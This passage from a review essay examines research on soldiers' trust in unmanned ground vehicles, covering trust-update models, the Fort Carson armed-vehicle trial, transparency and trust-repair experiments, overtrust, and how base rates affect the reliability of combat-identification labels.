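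A trust rating of 0.64 does not necessarily show undertrust, because a trust rating is not an estimate of a success rate. Giving failures more weight than successes can also be sensible, since a successful supply run may save a soldier a dangerous walk, but a failed one may leave a platoon without ammunition.

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick, checked their images for threats, and rated their trust after each trial. The drones' threat alerts were sometimes wrong. Using a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. The best-fitting weights were generally larger for failures than for successes.

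The rule did not fit everyone. Some people's trust rose and fell much more than it predicted, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. If some soldiers are like those four, more practice with a reliable vehicle may do little to raise their trust.

The model also assumes that people learn at once whether the robot succeeded. This is reasonable for a supply run, because people can see whether the supplies arrived. But a squad leader whose robot misses someone behind a sofa may never find out, and would then count a failure as a success.

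### Do failures really weigh more?

Some of the earliest evidence comes from industrial automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose gently while an automatic pump worked and dropped sharply both times it failed. A 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop after one or two failures among 20 successes.

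Yang and colleagues tested whether this would still happen if failures were common. They showed 150 pictures to 75 adults, who then tried to pick the familiar picture from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and gave a final answer. Then they learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

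| The aid's advice | First answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

Among people who were right both times, wrong advice lowered trust about 3.1 times as much as right advice raised it. Among those who were wrong both times, the ratio was about 2.6. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, which is clearly correct as a description of what happened.

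Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if the two have equal weight in Guo and Yang's rule, because someone whose trust is already high has more to lose than to gain. With equal weights, the loss after a failure is *a*/*b* times the gain after a success. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 71 out of 100, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 (71 to 29). This is not far below the observed ratios, so much of the asymmetry could reflect the trust people already had in the aid.

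*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a study of a robot that cleared a table, also found that a failure reduced trust more when the person's trust was higher. Guo and Yang's analysis is better evidence for unequal weights because it estimates the weights while allowing for each person's level of trust. Over long exposure, trust would come to match the vehicle's success rate if the weights were equal, but would settle lower if failures weighed more.

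The consequences of an error also affected how much trust people lost. Trust fell by 3.7 points when they ignored wrong advice and got the answer right, and by 5.0 points when they followed it and got the answer wrong. If soldiers react similarly, a fault in an exercise may reduce their trust less than one that injures somebody.

In Yang and colleagues' study, correct advice raised trust more among people who had first chosen the wrong picture than among those who had already chosen the right one. A weapon that hits its target may likewise impress a recruit more than it impresses an expert gunner, which might partly explain why only novices' trust rose in the 2010 machine-gun simulator. But Yang's participants were civilians, with an average age of 23, whose only risk was losing part of a bonus of up to $5.

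### Armed vehicles at Fort Carson

Soldiers who used real armed UGVs had much more to cope with. In the summer of 2020, the US Army held a month-long trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, which Roque (2020) described for the defence publication Janes. Soldiers in two converted Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robotic combat vehicles built on M113 armoured personnel carrier chassis.

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports results for 12 soldiers, all from one platoon. Four ran the control vehicles, and eight were operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles. They practised in a simulator and then in the field with the actual vehicles before the assessment.

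The four robotic-vehicle crews qualified in 23 of 28 live-fire engagements. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. Two crews qualified in all seven of their engagements and another in six. The least experienced crew qualified in only three because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The same soldiers gave the vehicles poor ratings. On a scale from 1 (very low agreement) to 7 (very high agreement), they rated statements about four qualities:

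| Quality | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safety | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

All eight averages are below the neutral score of 4. The gunners' rating for trustworthiness is only slightly below it, but the operators' is close to the lowest possible. The paper doesn't state how many answers went into each average, but the operators' average and standard deviation for trustworthiness fit seven whole-number answers (five 1s, a 2 and a 4). The gunners' averages fit six answers. That would make 13 answers from the eight soldiers in these crews, so some soldiers probably answered more than once.

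Operators had reason to be harsher, since they dealt directly with the vehicle's driving and the army had limited its speed in autonomous mode for safety. They also gave the crew's cameras and other systems for seeing what was going on the lowest trust ratings of any role, 25.9 out of 100 against 42.9 to 52.3 for the others. Faulty displays had made these systems harder to use. In discussions after the exercises, soldiers were worried about safety and reliability, and the researchers suspect that the soldiers didn't always know why something had gone wrong.

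Crews could shoot well with vehicles they trusted so little partly because they did many tasks by hand and were slow to use the automated functions. If an operator steers and a gunner aims, a hit is evidence of their skill and of a working gun and radio link, but not of the vehicle's ability to drive itself.

This could keep trust low even after a fault is fixed. Suppose an operator sees the autonomous mode fail twice on the first day and then drives by hand for the rest of the month. If software engineers fixed the fault on the third day, the operator would see none of the successes that could restore trust. In Guo and Yang's terms, *a* would stop growing, and more time with the vehicle would not change trust in its autonomous driving, however well the crew did.

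The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous capability low even though they had not used the autonomous driving mode. The researchers suggest that gunners may have picked up their operators' opinions. This is plausible for two people who work together all day, though the gunners may also have watched the vehicle move slowly and judged for themselves. If opinions spread in this way, a fault can lower the trust of soldiers who never saw it. Guo and Yang's rule cannot account for this because it counts only the robot's own successes and failures.

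The researchers also studied the crews less directly, by counting the types of words they used in four gunnery runs. Perception words, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6–8% of speech in a typical run but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers hope such counts could one day improve measures of trust. Four transcripts are too few to test this, and a crew may use fewer perception words simply because it can't find the target.

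Soldiers may well have been right to give the vehicles low ratings. Many of the systems were still in development, and Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the army's programme for new combat vehicles, acknowledged that the robots were "not there 100% yet", according to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*. But without figures for how often each function failed, we cannot tell whether the soldiers' trust matched the vehicles' reliability.

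The trial also can't show whether exposure lowered trust, because the researchers, like those who studied the Marines, report no ratings from before the training. The trial had no comparison group, and the robotic-vehicle crews included only eight soldiers, all from one platoon, so a few strong opinions could have changed the averages considerably. The trial is good evidence that training with a real vehicle can end in low trust, but much weaker evidence of why.

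Other trials suggest that trust depends partly on the vehicle. In November 2020, infantry soldiers finished a month with four lighter robotic vehicles at Fort Benning, Georgia. The U.S. Army presented the result favorably in an article headlined *‘Game Changer’ for RCVs at Fort Benning*. That headline is much weaker evidence of soldiers' trust than trust scores would be, but soldiers could reasonably have felt differently about a different machine.

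The heavier vehicles changed too. In the U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, an official describes the approach behind the next phase of trials as "Soldiers talk, we listen, and we fix". Guo and Yang's model assumes that a robot's ability stays the same. If the Army fixed the faults, a soldier who judged the later vehicles by their record at Fort Carson would trust them too little.

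### Riding in a driverless Stryker

Erwin's *Who's driving?* describes an earlier trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in which two soldiers rode in the back of a Stryker armoured vehicle as it drove itself along a programmed route. They had no direct view out and relied on cameras. A second Stryker followed with nobody aboard. Because the soldiers were inside the vehicle, they had a more personal stake in its driving than people who control a UGV from a distance.

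The researchers deliberately overloaded the soldiers with tasks. While the soldiers planned a reconnaissance route, icons appeared on their screens showing enemy fighters launching rocket-propelled grenades, and the soldiers had to find a way to approach unseen. Their comments over the six-week experiment led the researchers to think that robots could be a great help in combat but too much automation might be undesirable.

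John (2006), in *Army tests remote warfare, Soldier performance*, gives a more positive account of what appears to be the same trial, since the place, length and test manager all match. Software helped soldiers plan routes, prioritize targets and choose a weapon, and significantly reduced the time they took to engage threats. Sergeant First Class Jeremy Dose said he could see the battlefield better without much extra work.

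These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a soldier may welcome help choosing a weapon but be irritated when software takes over the route. But neither account includes trust ratings, and John worked in communications for the army centre that helped to develop the crew stations. The trial is therefore mainly useful for showing that soldiers' opinions can differ between functions, and that a faster crew may still want less automation.

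Patrick Nunez, the test manager, came away wanting to "let Soldiers know what the robot is thinking". A soldier who knows that a vehicle stopped because its sensors detected a ditch can count the stop as a success, but without that explanation the stop looks just like a fault.

### Showing what the vehicle is doing and why

Army researchers later tested this idea with a simulated UGV that accompanied an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had college students watch the vehicle's progress on a map and answer questions about it. The analysis covered 45 of the students, 15 in each of three groups.

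One group saw only the vehicle's current status, shown by green, yellow or red icons for its battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications. Another group also saw coloured zones marking dangers and advantages, such as shelling, difficult terrain or good radio reception. These showed the reasoning behind the vehicle's movements, or at least the information such reasoning would depend on. The last group's display also projected the vehicle's condition at the end of the route and showed which information was uncertain.

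The students filled in an 11-question version of the Jian scale before and after the task. Higher totals mean more trust, and the highest possible total is 77.

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Status and reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Status, reasoning and projections | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasoning without projections. A statistical test suggested that the changes differed between groups (p = .045), but pairwise comparisons found no significant differences. A second trust questionnaire, also completed before and after, showed no effect of the display (p = .68). On a third, completed only at the end, both fuller displays scored higher than status alone.

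These results are weak grounds for preferring any of the displays. The groups' average trust already differed by almost seven points before the task began, twice the largest change within any group. Boyce and colleagues accept that 15 people per group were too few and that the results would serve better as a pilot study. The students also only watched the vehicle and could not rely on it or override it.

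In the group with reasoning but no projections, 11 students mentioned the coloured zones as useful. In the group with projections, only three did, while 12 mentioned the basic status icons and none mentioned the icons for the vehicle's predicted condition. When the display was busier, most students seem to have relied on the simplest part of it. A soldier under fire would presumably have even less attention to spare for predictions such as the future battery level.

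That experiment varied what the display showed but did not test how explanations work when the robot makes mistakes. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) varied both the robot's explanations and its reliability. Participants watched a simulated squad and its robot go through a training course while also looking out for targets. In some runs the robot misunderstood events and acted wrongly. It always reported its actions, its reasons and the outcome it expected, and in some runs it also gave the underlying logic.

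Reliability had the stronger influence. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who had seen an error trusted the robot less than people who hadn't, and kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, as Guo and Yang's rule predicts. Their confidence in their own judgement of the robot stayed lower for the rest of the trials, an effect the rule doesn't cover.

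Fuller explanations raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. They did not affect how well participants spotted targets, how hard they felt they were working or how well they understood the situation. The army's account doesn't identify the participants as soldiers. It also gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how precisely the experiment measured these effects.

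An explanation could still be valuable without raising overall trust. If a robot explains that it went the wrong way because it mistook tall grass for a wall, the squad leader has good reason to trust it less in tall grass, but not on a road. That would help the squad leader decide where to use the robot, but a single trust score could not show this difference.

It is also unclear how often a faulty robot could explain its own fault. Software that mistakes grass for a wall doesn't detect the error, so its explanation at the time would be that there is a wall ahead. In a simulation, researchers can write the explanation themselves.

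### Promises after an error

A vehicle could also respond to a fault by apologising, denying responsibility or promising to do better. Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, in *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, note that such responses have mostly had disappointing results. In three earlier studies of autonomous vehicles, apologies and denials failed to restore trust, and explanations also failed in two of them. One other study found that both apologies and denials worked.

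At the University of Michigan, Esterwood and colleagues tested promises on 20 people recruited through advertisements. Participants sat in a driving simulator and monitored two UGVs while playing a simple game for points. Six times, a vehicle met an obstacle and asked the participant to take over the steering. Twice, a vehicle mistakenly stopped where there was no obstacle and failed to ask for help. The delays from these errors slightly reduced the participant's bonus.

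The vehicle then promised ten of the participants that it would ask for help next time, and said nothing to the other ten. Afterwards, everyone rated the vehicles' ability, integrity and benevolence, which together made up a trustworthiness score.

The promise raised the overall score by an estimated 0.59 points, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (uncertainty range −0.02 to 1.21, p = .059). Most of the increase came from benevolence ratings, which rose by 1.37 points. Ability ratings hardly changed (0.06 points), and the 0.33-point increase in integrity ratings could easily have been chance.

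That pattern could leave soldiers' trust poorly calibrated, because a promise can make a vehicle seem to care about its user without making it any less likely to stop in the middle of a road. Unless the software also changes, any trust the promise restores is unjustified and could contribute to overtrust. Each vehicle in the experiment made only one error, so the experiment did not test how a broken promise would affect trust.

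The difference between the groups suggests that a promise is better than silence, but the experiment didn't show that trust recovered. Esterwood and colleagues asked participants about robots in general beforehand, but had them rate the two vehicles only at the end. Without ratings just before and just after an error, the experiment couldn't measure how much trust participants lost or how much they regained. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

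They also found that participants with more experience of autonomous vehicles rated the UGVs as less trustworthy, by about one point for each extra point on the experience scale (p = .009). Perhaps these participants judged the UGVs' faults more severely because they had seen faults elsewhere. But the analysis estimated the effects of five factors from only 20 people, so a few unusual participants could have produced the result. One of the factors was familiarity with autonomous vehicles, which is so similar to experience that their effects may be hard to separate. None of the participants was recruited as a soldier, though some of the researchers worked for the US Army.

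### When the robots stop answering

A UGV can also fail by losing contact with the people who depend on it, a serious risk where an enemy is jamming radios. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, studied this kind of failure in Bristol, England. Their 22 participants were 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter, and none were serving soldiers.

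Each participant worked with two small wheeled robots to check a large room for gas leaks after an imaginary fire. The participant scanned codes that stood for ten gas valves. Half of the valves were damaged, and for these the participant had to call a robot over to complete the check. As in the Marines' experiment, hidden researchers drove the robots, and no participant voiced suspicion of this in the interviews afterwards.

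For half of the participants, communications failed after three minutes and came back after six. In between, anyone who called a robot received a message that it was unavailable, while the robot continued along its route. Participants filled in a 14-question trust scale before and after the search. Final trust was significantly lower among those who had lost contact.

Participants who experienced the interruption also sent the robots more messages during the search, an average of about 35 against 12 in the group without an interruption, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish instead of 6 minutes 15 seconds. Some stood and pressed the button again. The number of messages is an imperfect measure of distrust, because calling a robot that doesn't respond takes more attempts whether or not the person trusts it.

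Calling repeatedly without an answer may itself have reduced trust. One participant at first blamed a communications error, but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Others found the robots rude or selfish. Guo and Yang's rule requires a count of failures, but it's unclear whether a three-minute outage is one failure or ten. A soldier who keeps calling might count every unanswered call, while one who knows the radio is down might count a single fault and blame the radio.

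Most interviewees thought trust could recover, especially with a proper explanation. Several said their trust had risen once the robots responded again, but not to its original level. One said they would "go back to like half trust", knowing that a robot could suddenly cut out for a long time. These participants finished the experiment an average of about two and a half minutes after contact returned, so their trust had little time to recover.

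The interruption did not significantly reduce the number of checks that people completed with a robot's help. Those who had lost contact averaged about 4.4, against 4.9 in the other group. They reported less trust but went back to relying on the robots almost as much as before, probably because they couldn't complete the search any other way. Soldiers who have no other way to get ammunition forward may likewise keep relying on a UGV after it has failed.

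## When soldiers trust a vehicle too much

Soldiers may also keep relying on a UGV out of habit even when they have another way to do the job. Suppose a supply vehicle completes 95% of its trips on roads but only 60% in dense woods. A platoon sergeant first expects it to complete 70% of trips on any terrain. After a month of road trips, the sergeant expects 95% everywhere. That estimate is right for roads but 35 points too high for the woods, where the original estimate was 10 points too high.

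The aim is for soldiers to rely on the vehicle where it works and not where it doesn't, and they can't learn how it handles hard trips from a hundred easy ones. The sergeant now trusts the vehicle too much in the woods, though not elsewhere. The month would still look like a success on a questionnaire, because trust rose.

Familiarity may also make people less watchful. Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, cite driving research suggesting that long use of automation can reduce drivers' awareness of the road and slow their reactions to unexpected events. In *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, Seck (2026) describes a yearlong study prompted by a similar worry. It will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember with and without navigation aids. Neither example involves UGVs, but a squad that always sends the robot in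 first could plausibly become less watchful too.

### Trusted robots and unsuitable tasks

A good reputation might make people willing to use a robot for a job it isn't equipped to do. *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* (Yagoda, 2013) tested this with profiles of six real military UGVs, including the Talon and the PackBot. Yagoda recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 80 cents for about half an hour's work. None of the participants handled a robot.

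In the first experiment, 50 crowd workers read each robot's specifications, looked at its photo and rated how willing they would be to use it for 36 tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, a robot called FirstLook averaged 5.96 for searching an empty tunnel for a bomb but 2.14 for removing a hostage's restraints. Yagoda used these ratings to choose six tasks for each robot, three that suited it and three that didn't. Yagoda calls the robots "properly configured" for the suitable tasks, but bases this label on the crowd workers' ratings rather than on trials of the robots.

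The second experiment had 329 participants and added a star rating and a risk assessment to the profiles. The yellow stars showed how highly operators had supposedly rated the robot's past performance, and represented high, medium or low trust. The risk assessment described the operation as high-risk or low-risk. Each participant saw the same star rating and risk level for all six robots.

For each task, participants rated each robot's effectiveness, usefulness and ease of use, and their own willingness to use it. Yagoda combined all four into a score for "likelihood of robot use". The score appears to be the sum of 72 ratings, which would give a range from 72 to 504 and a neutral point of 288.

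| Robot | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the task, high trust | 339 | 330 |
| Suited to the task, low trust | 304 | 267 |
| Unsuited to the task, high trust | 259 | 263 |
| Unsuited to the task, low trust | 240 | 156 |

When risk was low, a suitable robot with a poor reputation scored well above an unsuitable one with a good reputation. When risk was high, they scored almost the same (267 and 263, p = .747). Yagoda concludes that a person is just as likely to use a trusted robot that lacks the necessary capabilities, and warns of serious consequences if this happens in real operations.

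That conclusion is too strong, because nobody chose between the two robots. The scores of 267 and 263 came from separate groups, and both are below the neutral point, so neither robot was popular. The data are also compatible with a true difference of about 30 points in favour of the suitable robot. The gap closed mainly because risk made people less willing to use the suitable robot with the poor reputation, while willingness to use the unsuitable, trusted robot hardly changed. The result therefore reflects undertrust in a capable robot as much as overtrust in an incapable one.

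Yagoda's regressions give better evidence of overtrust, because reputation made the most difference when the task was dangerous and the robot was unsuited to it. One step up in trust, from low to medium or from medium to high, raised a suitable robot's score by about 24 points and an unsuitable robot's by 31. High risk lowered those scores by about 14 and 30 points, respectively. For suitable robots, each step up in trust added 13 more points at high risk than at low risk, and for unsuitable ones it added 41 more.

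These factors explained only 15% of the variation in scores for suitable robots and 20% for unsuitable ones. (Some published figures are inconsistent. The standardised weights for unsuitable robots don't fit the unstandardised ones given here, and the tests imply about 356 participants instead of 329.)

Participants may also have been making a reasonable guess. If operators think highly of a robot, it is probably well made, and someone who has never seen it might infer that it can do more than its specifications suggest. A soldier who has driven it would have a better idea of what it can do. Yagoda's experiment shows that reputation can influence civilians' stated intentions, but it can't show whether experience with a robot reduces or increases this kind of overtrust.

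### Four groups of drivers

People who use the same machine can also differ in whether they trust it too much or too little. Neubauer and colleagues studied this with an army driving simulator on a moving platform. Participants followed a lead vehicle, as in a convoy, while pressing buttons to classify pedestrians. After driving without automation, they could choose when to hand over control of either speed alone or both speed and steering. The automation was reliable in some drives and unreliable in others.

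The researchers recruited 24 people, whom they don't describe as soldiers, and analysed the 19 with complete data. On average, trust rose above its level in the manual drive when the automation was reliable and fell when the automation was unreliable.

A statistical model then sorted the participants by age, personality, response to uncertainty, and initial trust, stress and workload. It found four groups:

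| Group | People | Response to the automation | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest, outgoing and open to change | 6 | Trusted it more when it was good, and reacted less when it was bad | Overtrust |
| Anxious about uncertainty | 6 | Lost much trust when full automation was bad | Undertrust |
| Agreeable but not very conscientious | 3 | Trusted it when it was good and less when full automation was bad | Best calibrated |
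| Youngest and most neurotic | 4 | Began with moderate to low trust and reacted badly to faults | Distrust from the start |

The evidence for overtrust is indirect. It consists of the first group's personality traits, their trust ratings, and the emotions that software inferred from video of their faces. They showed more anger and fear when they drove than when the automation did, but people may look angry at the wheel because steering while classifying pedestrians is hard. It would be better evidence if they left unreliable automation on when they could have driven more safely themselves, but the researchers don't report this for each group.

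Groups of three to six people are also too small to show how common each type is. Because the model used initial trust to form the groups, it is unsurprising that one group started with less trust.

Other research supports the general idea that people differ in this way. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) divided participants in a driving study into confident and sceptical groups. The confident group began with more trust, lost it more slowly after a fault and regained more of it. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), "disbelievers" finished with the least trust in the robot and had lower expectations of automation in general.

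If soldiers differ like this, the same training won't suit them all. The Army Research Laboratory's *Personality-based approach may be key to partnering with robots* (2020) suggests that people prone to overtrust need help adjusting their expectations and taking over at the right time. It also suggests that similar help could make people who already dislike automation dislike it more. This is plausible, but the convoy study did not test such help.

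### What an average can hide

Average trust scores are hard to interpret because soldiers differ. If some soldiers in a platoon expect too much of a vehicle and the rest expect too little, the platoon's average expectation can still be exactly right.

A hypothetical vehicle crosses rough ground successfully 70% of the time. Half of the platoon expects it to succeed 95% of the time and the other half expects 45%, so the average expectation is 70%. Training then brings the first group down to 75% and the second up to 65%. The average is still 70%, so a comparison of averages would show no effect, even though each soldier's error fell from 25 points to 5. The average would also have stayed at 70% if training had done the opposite and moved the two groups from 75% and 65% to 95% and 45%.

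The same thing could have happened in the 2010 machine-gun simulator, where experienced soldiers' average trust barely changed. Publishing each soldier's change in score would show whether some came to trust the vehicle more and others less. To find out whether their trust became more accurate, researchers would also have to compare the soldiers' expectations with the vehicle's record.

### Raising trust or teaching limits

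Some people who want soldiers to use UGVs see low trust as the main obstacle. Solving this is becoming more urgent as the Pentagon starts to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots (Croxton, 2026). Robots can't protect soldiers who don't use them. Yagoda describes how Timothy Johns, a US Navy bomb-disposal specialist, entered a house in Baquba, Iraq, to look for a bomb instead of sending a robot. The bomb exploded as he turned to leave.

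The best argument for raising trust is that soldiers have to use a vehicle to find out what it can do. The crews at Fort Carson did so much by hand that they had few chances to find out. Slightly more trust than the evidence supports might help them overcome their initial reluctance, and experience could then correct any excess trust.

People who favour calibration can reply that an army can require crews to use the automation in training. If a crew has to run the autonomous mode on a road, in tall grass and through a ditch, it will learn where the mode works without anyone having to talk up the vehicle. Johns also based his decision on more than the fact that people had already been walking around the area. He said the robot's reliability was "sporadic inside compounds and buildings", and a general campaign for trust would not have made it more reliable there.

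Teaching soldiers a robot's limits need not make them use it less. A robot that fails half the time may still be worth sending into a building first if a failure would waste only ten minutes. Soldiers need an accurate idea of how often the robot fails and what the consequences of a failure would be.

Calibrating soldiers' trust is now an official aim in the United States. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which sponsored the army questionnaire that Mezzacappa and colleagues developed.

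Supporters of raising trust could reasonably reply that warnings can put people off a machine that works. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) ran an online search-and-rescue game in which participants decided after each round whether to accept a robot's results. In one version the robot did well every round, but after the third round it began to warn that it would not identify targets accurately. The number of people who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13. In another version the robot did badly every round but apologised and promised to improve, and the number rose from 10 to 18.

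The experiment was small and preliminary, and participants began to ignore the messages after two rounds. The warnings were also false. A true warning about a particular task might have made people more selective instead of generally suspicious. Still, the results suggest that an instructor's words, like the robot's, could lead people to rely on a robot more or less than its performance justifies.

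What soldiers learn about a vehicle's limits can go out of date. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the Special Forces' training chief argues that battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. If a software update fixes a vehicle's trouble with tall grass, soldiers who learned about the old fault will underuse the vehicle. An update can also introduce new faults, so soldiers' earlier confidence may no longer be justified. Training that teaches a vehicle's limits and training that builds confidence in it would both have to be repeated when the vehicle changes.

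### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026) offer a way around part of this dispute. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, they argue that a team needs enough trust for the task at hand, not as much trust as possible. They call this "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. For example, a slow robot mapping an empty building needs little trust to work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians should be under closer human control.

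If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it. If the robot is poorly suited to the task, the team should dampen trust, for example with a timely warning. The team can also reduce the trust that the task requires by giving a person more control. The platoon sergeant with the supply vehicle could let it drive itself on the road and have an operator steer it through the woods. Soldiers could then use the vehicle without trusting it to handle the woods alone.

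This seems a better goal for training than a high trust score, but taking control requires a working radio link and an operator with attention to spare, and a unit under attack may have neither. A squad can also trust a robot enough to send it in and still be wrong about what it can do, so sufficient trust is safe only if someone keeps checking the robot's abilities. Nobody has yet tested Webb and Hunt's outline as a whole. It calls for estimating trust during a mission from signs such as how closely a person's movements match the robot's, and their evidence for that sign comes from the 22 people in the Bristol gas-leak experiment.

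The vehicle and its load also affect how much precision is worth the effort. Croxton reports that many American UGVs are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. If soldiers trust a cheap vehicle too much, their army may lose only the machine and some ammunition, unless the vehicle is carrying a casualty.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) criticises how militaries talk about trust. Drawing on American, British and Australian defence documents, it argues that the language of trust helps speed the adoption of military robots and AI while diverting attention from whom they will be used against and why. A US strategy, for example, states that trust "enables rapid adoption and operationalization of new technology". An Australian army plan shows "Trusted Autonomy" replacing existing equipment, as if the trust were assured.

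Defence officials could reply that some of the same documents call for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust, and that a British one treats trust as a limit on what people will let machines do. Soldiers also need to know whether a vehicle will stop at a ditch, whatever the war's purpose. The article acknowledges that it does not show how this language affects military practice or policy. But its central objection applies to calibrating trust as much as to raising it, because a squad could know exactly how often its UGV finds the people it is looking for and still not know whether it should be looking for them.

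## Trust when it is unclear who or what is a threat

A soldier can know exactly how well a UGV works and still be unsure what it has found. For example, a squad leader's UGV might send back a picture of a figure in a doorway, holding something long and dark. Even with a working camera and a good radio link, the figure could be a fighter with a rifle, a farmer with a hoe or a soldier from the next platoon.

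### Danger and ambiguity

A mined road that engineers have marked with warning signs is dangerous but not ambiguous, so the squad leader can weigh the chance of losing a vehicle against the value of its load. A figure in a doorway may be harmless, but the situation is ambiguous because what the squad can see fits several interpretations, and the right action depends on which one is true.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, similarly distinguish known risk from ambiguity. People face a known risk when they have the odds, such as a 50% chance of success, and ambiguity when important information is clearly missing. Soldiers can use a vehicle's record of completed trips to judge risk, but not to determine what a person is holding.

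Several different things can be unclear, and a robot helps with some more than others.

| What is unclear | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The figure could be a fighter, a civilian or a friendly soldier | A better picture, or a reply from a friendly radio device |
| Intent | He has a rifle, but may only be guarding his house | Time, his movements, his response to a warning |
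| The rules | He belongs to a local militia that the orders don't mention | A commander or a legal adviser |
| The machine's own state | The robot reports an empty room, but dust may cover the lens | A self-test or another sensor |

A sharper camera can establish who someone is without helping soldiers apply the rules of engagement. A squad that has learned to trust a robot's camera might therefore trust the robot too much if its software also starts to assess intent.

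Engineers sometimes use "ambiguity" more narrowly. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) uses the word only when it is unclear which object a piece of evidence belongs to. If two men walk behind a wall, one of them with a rifle, and both come out with their hands hidden, software that correctly recognised the rifle may now label the wrong man "armed". The paper also allows for objects that fit none of the expected categories. Without this allowance, software with only the categories "combatant" and "civilian" has to put an army medic in one of them.

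### The same machine in two places

How much a soldier should trust a machine depends on where it is used, even if its accuracy stays the same. For example, a classifier might correctly identify 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. The table shows what would happen if it labelled 2,000 people in three different places.

| Combatants among the 2,000 | Combatants labelled "combatant" | Civilians labelled "combatant" | Chance that a "combatant" label is right |
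|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (half) | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 (one in 20) | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 20 (one in 100) | 19 | 99 | 16% |

If *p* is the share of combatants among the people present, the chance that a "combatant" label is right is:

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

As combatants get rarer, "combatant" labels are wrong more often because there are more civilians to mislabel, while "civilian" labels are wrong less often. When half of the people are combatants, 5% of "civilian" labels are wrong, compared with about 0.3% (5 out of 1,810) when one in 20 is a combatant.

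If a platoon trains with this classifier on a range where half of the targets are hostile, its soldiers learn to act on a "combatant" label, and reasonably so, because only one such label in 20 is wrong. In a market town where one person in 20 is a combatant, half of the "combatant" labels would be wrong, even though the software is as accurate as before. To make the label as reliable in the town as it was on the range, engineers would have to cut the error rate on civilians from one in 20 to one in 380.

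More practice on the range would make this worse by strengthening a habit that is wrong for the town. When officers state how accurate an armed vehicle would have to be, their figure means little unless they also say where the vehicle will operate.

A human check can help a good deal, but only if it is independent of the classifier. In the town, the classifier labels 95 combatants and 95 civilians as combatants. A squad leader who judges each person afresh and is right 80% of the time would confirm 76 of the combatants and 19 of the civilians, so 80% of the confirmed labels would be right, up from 50% before the check. A squad leader who tends to see whatever the label suggests would confirm nearly all 190, so the check would barely help.

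### What "unknown" means

Armies faced this problem long before software could identify objects in images. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two systems meant to stop soldiers from firing on their own side. A gunner aims a microwave or laser signal at a possible target, and a signal that comes back identifies the target as a friend. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* explains that the system reports "unknown" if nothing comes back.

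"Unknown" means only that no friendly reply arrived, which could be because the person is an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a flat battery. If a gunner checked 50 friendly soldiers, 40 civilians and 10 enemies, and nine in ten friendly devices worked, the gunner would get 45 friendly replies and 55 "unknowns". Only 10 of the 55 (18%) would be enemies. If the 40 civilians were enemies instead, 91% of the "unknowns" would be enemies. The gunner can safely believe a friendly reply in both cases, but should treat "unknown" very differently in each.

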